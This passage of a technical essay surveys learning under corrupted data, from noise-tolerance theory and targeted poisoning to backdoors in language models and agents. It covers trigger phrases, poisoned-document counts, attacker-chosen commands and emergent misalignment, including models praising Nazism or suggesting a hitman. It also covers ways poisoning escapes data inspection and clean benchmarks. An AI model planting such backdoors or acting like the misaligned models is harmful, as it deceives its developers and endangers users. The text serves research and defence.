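The usual remedy is trimming, in which the developer fits a model, discards the examples with the largest losses and fits again. Osama and colleagues propose a smoother version called robust risk minimisation. The developer has to supply only an upper limit b on the corrupted share. The method chooses a model h and a weight wᵢ for each of the n examples to minimise

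Σ wᵢ · (loss of h on example i), subject to −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ ≥ ln((1 − b)n).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The left side of the constraint is their entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal. The constraint requires the weights to be at least as spread out as equal weights on a fraction 1 − b of the data, so the method can't put all the weight on a few easy examples.

Suppose a developer has ten readings of some quantity: three 9s, three 10s, three 11s and a faulty 50. The model is a single number, the loss is squared error, and the developer allows for 20% corruption.

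1. The method starts with equal weights, so its first estimate is the average, 14.
2. It computes each reading's loss. The faulty reading has a loss of 1,296, and the others have losses between 9 and 25.
3. It makes each weight proportional to exp(−loss/λ), with λ chosen so that the weights just satisfy the entropy constraint. Here λ is about 12.5. The 50 gets practically no weight, each 11 gets 18% and each 9 gets 5%.
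4. It computes the weighted average, 10.4, and goes back to step 2.

The second round gives 10.3, and later rounds approach 10. The 11s counted for more at first only because they were closer to the bad initial estimate. A bad initial estimate can be more serious in other problems, because Osama and colleagues guarantee only that the method converges to a critical point, which may not be the best solution.

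Robust risk minimisation worked well against outliers in experiments. In a linear regression on 40 examples, 20% of which had very noisy labels, it and an earlier method called Sever both reduced the error by almost half compared with ordinary training. In a classification problem where 5% of the examples came from a mislabelled cluster, ordinary training and Sever both shifted the decision boundary towards the cluster, while robust risk minimisation hardly moved it.

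But nobody designed these corruptions to defeat the method, which relies on corrupted examples having high losses. An adversary can choose corruptions with low losses. Of the 10,000 examples of u and v, 100 label v as 1 and 100 label it as 0. If the first fit predicts 1 at v, the examples labeled 0 have the higher loss and lose most of their weight, whether or not they are correct. Trimming also discards correct examples that are unusual, such as patients with a rare form of a disease.

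### The cost in computing time

Finding the model with the fewest errors can take far too long. For Boolean rules that require several conditions to hold at once, Kearns and Li show that the search resembles set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Each condition excludes some negative examples, and the learner needs a few conditions that together exclude nearly all of them. They prove that an efficient learner for these rules that tolerated malicious noise close to the limit would give a better approximation algorithm for set cover than any known at the time.

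They also give a general way to make an efficient algorithm tolerate some malicious noise. Suppose the algorithm needs 1,000 clean examples to have at least a 50% chance of finding a very accurate model, the malicious rate is 0.69%, and we want an error below 10%.

1. The learner draws 1,000 examples and runs the algorithm on them as if they were clean. The chance that they really are all clean is about 1 in 1,000.
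2. It repeats this with new samples. After about 6,000 runs, the chance that at least one has used a clean sample and succeeded is 95%.
3. It tests all 6,000 models on a large new sample from the same corrupted source. A model with a clean error of 1.25% or less will be wrong on fewer than 2% of the test examples on average, while one with a clean error above 10% will be wrong on more than 9.9%.
4. It keeps the model with the fewest test errors.

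In general, this method tolerates a malicious rate of roughly ln(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original algorithm needs. In this example the rate is 0.69%, far below the 9.1% limit for an error of 10%. The running time is polynomial, which counts as efficient in this theory, but training a large neural network 6,000 times would be impractical.

Blanc's algorithm for malicious noise needs few rounds, but each round calls a procedure for empirical risk minimisation, so the hard search remains. Stronger assumptions about the inputs can help. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes efficient algorithms for linear separators that tolerate higher rates of malicious noise when the inputs follow a uniform or similarly regular distribution. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021)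 achieves nearly the best possible tolerance under such assumptions and extends the result to nasty noise.

### Does it help to hide the data?

By training on a random subset of a larger sample, as described earlier, a learner can largely remove the advantage that an adversary who sees the sample has over one who must choose a distribution in advance. Blanc and Valiant therefore conclude that keeping a data set private adds little robustness.

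In Blanc and Valiant's general bound, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original. They also show that some increase is unavoidable, using the task of estimating how many different values a uniform distribution can take. If there are a million possible values, repeats start to appear after roughly a thousand draws, and the learner can estimate the total from how often they occur. An adversary who can delete examples after seeing them can remove the repeats, and the learner then needs on the order of a million draws, roughly the square of the original number. Blanc and Valiant add that researchers have since found a task with infinitely many possible examples where a finite sample is enough against an adversary who commits in advance, but not against one who sees the data.

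### Does it matter who picks the examples?

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare what efficient algorithms can do against the two adversaries. If an algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder. An efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one with error of about

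ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. If the first learner reaches the limit η/(1 − η), the second reaches 2η, which is the limit for nasty noise.

The conversion works because replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another. A learner that tolerates malicious noise already handles the additions. Removing examples effectively changes the distribution of inputs, and the learner works for every such distribution. The extra η arises because the distribution it learns can differ from the clean one by that much.

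The argument fails for an algorithm designed for one known distribution, where nasty noise can do far more harm than malicious noise. Assuming that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct problems that efficient algorithms can learn accurately under malicious noise but can't learn even to 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a thousandth of the rate. The ratio between the two noise rates can be made arbitrarily large.

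In these problems, some examples encode a secret key in a redundant code, and the rest are predictable only with the key. A malicious adversary can add a false copy of a key example, but the true copy usually remains. The learner can tell from the contradiction that someone has tampered with that part of the key, treat that part as missing, and reconstruct it from the rest. A nasty adversary changes the true copies themselves and leaves no contradiction. The encoded key contains few 1s, so the adversary can erase it by changing them all to 0s, which uses little of the budget.

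The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label never changes their output. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can imitate one nasty replacement by adding two examples, one to cancel an honest example and one to take its place. Contradictions can therefore be useful evidence, which a developer may lose by deleting them automatically.

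It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. The learning problems known to have a large gap are artificial, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether any natural problem has one. The gap also applies only to learners with limited computing time. A learner with unlimited time could search every model and get an error proportional to η against either adversary.

### What survives of the Bayes-risk analysis

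An adversary who commits in advance still produces a single corrupted distribution P̃, and some kernel still connects it to P. The data processing equality therefore holds, but the learner doesn't know which kernel to use in it. All the learner knows is that P lies within a total variation distance η of P̃. (If the adversary sees the sample, training on a random subset brings the problem close to this one.)

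This rules out exact loss correction. In the example with u and v, a correction that restores the right answer under one target gives the wrong answer under the other.

What remains is a worst case over every clean distribution within the budget. Under zero-one loss, a model h with risk R̃(h) on the corrupted data can have a clean risk as high as

R̃(h) + η,

or 1 if that is smaller, by the total variation bound. The penalty is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest corrupted risk also has the best worst case. If the learner also knows that a target in the class determines the labels, fewer clean distributions are possible, which is how randomised answers can do better.

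Case M shows how much a known kernel is worth. Half of the positives are missing, and the total variation distance is 0.275.

| Rule | Risk on the records | Worst clean risk within the budget | Actual clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Predict 1 after a positive test | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

A developer who knows only the budget would predict 0 for everyone, because that rule has the better guarantee, but its actual clean risk is as high as the guarantee allows. A developer who knows that half of the positives are missing can correct the loss and choose the other rule, which has a clean risk of 0.15.

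## Which harms does average risk fail to show?

Clean risk is an average, so it can be low even when the learner has rare but severe failures. It also doesn't measure errors on inputs that the clean distribution leaves out.

### A trigger in one input in a million

Suppose a backdoor makes a model fail whenever the input contains a certain trigger, and one input in a million contains it. The backdoor changes at most one prediction in a million, so it raises the average zero-one risk by at most 0.000001. Suppose each triggered failure does ten million units of harm, while an ordinary mistake does one. The expected harm from the backdoor is then 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 units per input. If the model makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of inputs, they add 0.05 units per input. The backdoor therefore does 200 times as much harm as the ordinary mistakes, but it raises the error rate from 5% to at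 most 5.0001%.

Random testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor. A test set of 100,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of containing the trigger, and the developer would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it as often as they like after deployment, so its frequency in past data may be a poor guide to how often it will appear.

This is consistent with the total variation bounds, which grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. If corruption affects one training example in a million, the learned model's excess clean risk is at most 0.000002 under zero-one loss, but the limit rises to 20 if the largest loss is ten million.

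### Changing the loss and the test distribution

Average risk can miss these harms because of the chosen loss and test distribution, and the definition of Bayes risk allows any choice of either. A developer can use a weighted loss that assigns ten million units to the severe failure, or measure worst-group risk, the highest error rate among several groups of inputs. If one group consists of the inputs with the trigger, the backdoored model's worst-group risk is 100%.

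To choose the weights, the developer has to foresee the consequence, for example that an agent might delete a customer's files. The developer can often do this without knowing what would cause the deletion. But to measure the weighted risk, the developer also needs test inputs that contain the trigger, and there are about 141 trillion possible triggers of just ten lower-case letters. Taking the worst case over every possible group doesn't help, because any model that ever makes a mistake has an error rate of 100% on the group of inputs it gets wrong.

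### An adversary who knows the test input

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants an error on a particular input, such as their own loan application. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines this attack formally. The attacker sees the clean training sample, the test input and its true label, then changes up to b training examples. The learner trains on the altered sample without knowing the target. Its targeted error is the probability, over random samples and test inputs, that some allowed change makes its prediction on the test input wrong.

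Gao and colleagues first assume that some model in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. If the budget b shrinks to a negligible share of the sample as the sample grows, every class that is learnable without an attack remains learnable. If b stays a fixed share, the adversary can drive the expected error to 100% for some classes.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the adversary can change a share η of the examples, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is dη up to constant factors, where d is again the VC dimension. Straight lines in the plane, for example, have VC dimension 3 because they can divide some set of three points in all eight ways but can't divide any set of four points in all sixteen.

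An example shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose ten rare inputs each have a probability of 0.2%, and the class allows any combination of labels on them. One common input with a known label has the remaining 98%. In a sample of 100,000, each rare input appears about 200 times. An adversary who can change 100 examples, or 0.1% of the sample, can hide the true label of one rare input by reversing half of its labels, as nasty noise allows.

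Suppose 10 rare inputs each make up 0.2% of test cases, and an adversary can corrupt enough training data to hide the correct label of only one. An untargeted adversary has to pick that input in advance, so the model will be wrong on at most 0.2% of test cases. A targeted adversary sees the test input first and can attack whichever rare input comes up. This makes 2% of test cases vulnerable, and for some choice of true labels the learner gets at least half of these wrong, so its targeted error is at least 1%. With 100 such inputs, it would be at least 10%.

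The finished model's clean risk doesn't show this vulnerability, because each attack spoils the prediction for only one rare input and the error rate is still at most about 0.2%. The targeted error also counts the people the attacker could have chosen instead.

To reach an error proportional to dη, Hanneke and colleagues split the sample into about seven parts for every example the adversary can change, train a model on each part and take a majority vote. Each altered example then affects only one vote, which also allows individual predictions to be certified.

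Gao and colleagues used real data to test targeted attacks on several kinds of model. They found that more accurate models, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable, perhaps because they fit individual training examples more closely. Two standard ways of limiting overfitting didn't help. A developer who chooses the model with the lowest average risk may therefore choose one that is easier to target.

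### When every model makes mistakes

Targeted attacks are much more powerful when even the best model in the class is sometimes wrong. Suppose there is a single input whose label is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so every rule has an error rate of at least 50%. A sample of 10,000 labels will contain 5,000 ones, give or take about 50. If the learner predicts the more common label, an adversary who knows the test example's true label and can change 100 training labels can give the wrong label the majority about 98% of the time. This raises the error rate from 50% to about 98%. With a million labels, the adversary would need 1,000 changes for the same effect, which is only 0.1% of the sample.

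Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. For any class with at least two models, there is a distribution on which an adversary can force an error of about twice the best achievable risk or more, and the budget needed shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n examples. As the label 1 becomes more common in the data, a deterministic learner must at some point switch from predicting 0 to predicting 1, and near that point a small change to the sample reverses the prediction. They also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best risk, plus a constant times dη.

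The negative result doesn't apply to randomised learners. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised learner can keep its excess error to about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. The learner picks a model at random, with higher probability for models that make fewer mistakes on the sample, so a small change to the sample changes the prediction only slightly.

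In the example with one input, the learner could predict 1 with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of ones rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 1% of the labels then moves this probability by only 5 percentage points, and the error under attack is 55% instead of 98%. Whatever the true share of ones, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points above the best possible, if we ignore sampling error.

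This is still much worse than when a perfect model exists. With d = 1 and a budget of 0.01%, √(dη) is 1%, which is 100 times dη. Chornomaz and colleagues show that more data doesn't remove the problem, because for every learner there is a distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

The theorems above measure the adversary's budget mainly as a share of the data. For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples often seems to matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues designed their October 2025 experiment to separate the effects of number and share. In it, 250 documents made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

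They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. In each of these settings, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each number, which made 72 models in total.

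The test for gibberish measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. A rise of more than 50 counted as success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, more than 20 times their share for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed a poisoned share of 0.1%, which would be about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

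Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

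Anthropic says the result applies to simple backdoors that cause low-stakes behaviour. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage. The team also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Counts and shares

The theory of corrupted distributions may explain why the share of poisoned text mattered so little. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, every training example that contains it comes from the attacker. The best model for the corrupted distribution therefore writes gibberish after the trigger, whether poisoned documents make up 1% or 0.00016% of the data. The experiment measured how many examples a real network needs to learn this rule.

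The share of examples that are poisoned matters when poisoned and clean examples have the same inputs but conflicting labels. In the medical problem, for example, an adversary had to change 20% of all the examples to reverse the prediction after a positive test.

The number needed also varies a lot between tasks, so the figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant hidden tool calls in an agent by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small sets of extra weights that developers add to a model, found that 23 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor.

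The number of poisoned examples isn't a complete measure either, because clean data can make them more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to requests from "Michael". They fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

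They explain this with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with German, and a penalty on large changes favours the task. The clean examples show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones of the same kind, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

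L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty holds back a link with the task and with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration, which gives these values:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the trait, L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |

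The formula accounts for both the effect of clean data and the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples. But it wrongly implies that poisoned data alone never work. A different model learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

Clean data strengthened the backdoor most when they closely resembled the poisoned data. General instruction data did not strengthen it in the German experiment. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by training on it together with similar clean data.

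### Whether backdoors last, and whether clean tests reveal them

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives the rest of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on a particular company's computers.

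With this trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, though they trained only one model at that level. A backdoor that makes an agent issue a command may therefore need far more poisoned documents than one that makes a model produce gibberish.

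Average risk can also depend heavily on which users one averages over. The company-specific trigger might be very rare among all users but appear in most requests from the company's own staff.

In two other studies, later training weakened the effect of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison that shifts a model's preferences between named entities. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. We can't yet say in general whether backdoors last longer in larger models.

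A backdoor that lasts barely changes a model's scores on clean tests. Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks with poisoned training data and 58.3% without it. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* had clean accuracy between 94.5% and 96.8%, whether or not they had a working backdoor.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, find the same thing in a model simple enough to solve exactly. If an attacker poisons a share π of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so if 0.1% of the class is poisoned, the change is on the order of one in a million. They also find that an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong to compensate if the network's features are fixed, but only about 3 times as strong if the network learns them.

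*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how a language model's average performance on clean text worsens as the share of poisoned text grows. Even a perfect prediction of this average wouldn't show whether a particular trigger works.

### Bad data on one task, bad behaviour on others

Corrupted data can also change how a model behaves on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning set. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. The original model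 never gave misaligned answers to these questions. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. They suggest that the model responds to the intent the answers seem to imply. They also found the effect in a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

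Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data and models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, because some questions bring out far more misalignment than others.

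A risk computed on coding requests can't show any of this. Two models could write exactly the same code, and so have the same risk under every loss, but answer all other questions differently. The total variation bounds don't help either, because the distance between coding requests and everyday conversations is close to 1, and at that distance the bounds allow almost any change in risk.

Many models fit the fine-tuning data, and which one a developer ends up with depends on the network's earlier training and on the optimiser. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) points to evidence that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the network than a change limited to one task.

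Inspecting the data may not reveal these harms. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers and removed any numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training another model on what was left could still make it misaligned.

Developers rarely train on data as narrow as the data in these experiments. They usually mix in a lot of ordinary data, which might prevent the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations. They then asked the same questions in the usual way and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

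| Model and share of insecure code | Usual format | Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing in ordinary data thus removed nearly all the misalignment that a standard test would find, but the models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad examples. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code had a similar result. The models trained on insecure code for teaching, which had looked safe in the original experiment, were also misaligned when prompts contained cues from their training.

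Developers sometimes use a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. They hope the model will then misbehave only when it gets that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that other instructions of a similar form could also trigger the misalignment, even ones with the opposite meaning. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make the problem worse. When they trained only on examples of cheating with such an instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned. When they replaced 80% of these examples with clean ones under an ordinary instruction, that rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary instruction stayed at about 4.5%.

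The cues can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Nobody had planted fishing as a trigger, so a developer would have had to think of it before any weighted or worst-group risk could include it.

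## Do these results apply to human preferences and automatic rewards?

Developers train language models on people's choices between two answers and on the outputs of automatic checkers. The theory applies to human choices almost unchanged, provided that each pair of answers has a true preference. It applies less well to checkers, because the model being trained determines which of the checker's errors matter.

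### What counts as the label

To collect preferences, a developer shows an annotator a prompt and two answers and asks which is better. The usual model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assigns each answer a hidden reward. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(reward of a − reward of b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first fits a reward model to the choices, then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model directly to the choices, without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of giving that answer and the original model's.

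In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem. A program compares each answer with an answer key or runs it against tests and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

| | Preferences | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and two answers | A problem and an answer the model wrote |
| True label | Which answer is better | Whether the answer is correct |
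| Recorded label | The annotator's choice | The checker's verdict |
| Kernel | The chance that the recorded choice is wrong | The rates of false positives and false negatives |
| Clean objective | Fit the true preferences | Give as many correct answers as possible |

### Correcting for flipped preferences

Let z be the first answer's reward minus the second's, according to the model. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is L(z) = −log σ(z), and otherwise it is L(−z). Suppose each choice flips with a known probability ε. This is symmetric label noise with two classes, so backward correction gives the loss

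L̂(z) = ((1 − ε)·L(z) − ε·L(−z)) / (1 − 2ε).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to preferences. It proves that the resulting method, robust DPO, needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean data, the same factor as for symmetric label noise.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% of the recorded choices are flipped. Then A is the recorded choice only 56% of the time. Ordinary DPO still ranks A higher, but with β = 1 it multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.27 instead of 4. The corrected loss restores the factor of 4, given enough data. But as with other backward-corrected log losses, a model that sees each pair only once can keep lowering its training loss by increasing the odds of every recorded choice, including the flipped ones.

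Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that completes film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. With clean preferences, DPO reached an average reward of 0.99. With 40% of the preferences flipped, DPO ended at 0.88, while robust DPO reached 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The test suited the theory well because the flips were random and the researchers had discarded pairs whose true rewards were close.

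Training with a symmetric loss doesn't require knowing the flip rate. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the log loss in DPO with losses such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ). They proved that, with unlimited data, the learned rewards rank answers in the same order as the true rewards, and that the right order is enough to improve on the original model. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two standard data sets. The table shows the percentage of times another language model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

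| Method | Anthropic HH, no added flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though it had the true flip rate. Perhaps this is because uniform flips don't change the order of the answers, so the correction mainly strengthens the learned preferences. The sigmoid loss did best, but it was already ahead without added flips, so either the original data contain errors or the loss has some other advantage. Its lead over DPO on UltraFeedback did grow from 3.0 to 5.2 points with the added flips, which suggests some robustness.

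Nishimori and colleagues also argue that one-sided errors are equivalent to symmetric ones, because swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the label. This works if the answers are in random order, but it doesn't cover one of their own motivating examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers whatever their quality. Suppose readers prefer GPT-4's answer 40% of the time, and the annotator wrongly picks it in 40% of the comparisons it should lose. It then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the recorded comparisons. Swapping the answers doesn't help, because the annotator favours GPT-4's answer in either position. Any reasonable loss will therefore lead the model to prefer GPT-4's answer.

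### Is disagreement noise?

People disagree partly because they want different things. Chowdhury and colleagues, however, count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise, and Nishimori and colleagues assume a true reward that agrees with the majority on every pair.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, and all of them report their preferences honestly. The records would look the same if everyone preferred the short answer but 40% of the choices were mistakes. A correction that assumes an error rate of ε = 0.4 turns the recorded share of 0.6 into (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 1. This is right if the choices for the long answer were mistakes, but if they were honest, the correction trains the model as if nobody preferred long answers. One choice from each person isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, but asking the same people again could be. People with settled tastes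 would nearly always repeat their choice, while people who make mistakes 40% of the time would repeat it only 52% of the time.

Whether disagreement counts as noise therefore depends on the clean distribution the developer has in mind. If that distribution describes the choices of randomly selected users, honest disagreement is part of the Bayes risk and needs no correction. If it describes the judgements of a medical expert, a layperson's different choice may well be an error. A developer can't learn from the choice data whose preferences to aim for.

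Sometimes no reward can agree with the majority on every pair of answers. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would have to score A higher than itself, which is impossible. Removing noise can't fix this, because the conflict exists even when every user reports their preferences correctly.

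### A checker's errors as a kernel

A checker's kernel has two error rates. The false-positive rate ρ₀ is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ₁ is the chance that it rejects a correct one.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 1 − ρ₁ | ρ₀ |
| Checker rejects | ρ₁ | 1 − ρ₀ |

Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the checker's verdict. The average verdict is ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)·r, so the corrected reward is

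r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

For ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2 this is (r̃ − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct answer receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this correction and finds that GRPO, the most common training algorithm, cancels it. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to a problem from each reward, then divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. If the checker accepts one answer out of four, the accepted answer gets a normalised score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in the update without normalising them.

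Cai and colleagues also propose a version that requires only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones ρ₁ − 1. With the rates above, the average weight is 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely and correct ones more likely. To estimate ρ₁, they had a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, this method raised the average accuracy of four models by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over an uncorrected rule-based checker.

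Using a language model as the only checker worked much worse. The largest of the four models averaged 29.6%, compared with 41.1% for the rule-based checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. One of these studies measured both kinds of checker on the same mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

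### Does noise only slow training down?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random checker errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. Let J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, and let p be the share of wrong answers among those the model gives to a problem. In their simplified model of GRPO, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −c · J · p²(1 − p)² / s,

where c is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the checker is. If J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. They trained a model to write Python programs with different amounts of added noise, and accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

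*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse model. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by pointing to the penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In a simple version without GRPO's normalisation, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved. Noise multiplies the useful part of the reward by J but doesn't change the penalty, which has the same effect as raising β to β/J. The best model's odds of a correct answer are then the original odds times e^(J/β). With β = 0.5 and an original accuracy of 20%, the final accuracy is 65% with a perfect checker but only 50% with J = 0.7. Correcting the reward or lowering β can close this gap, but longer training can't.

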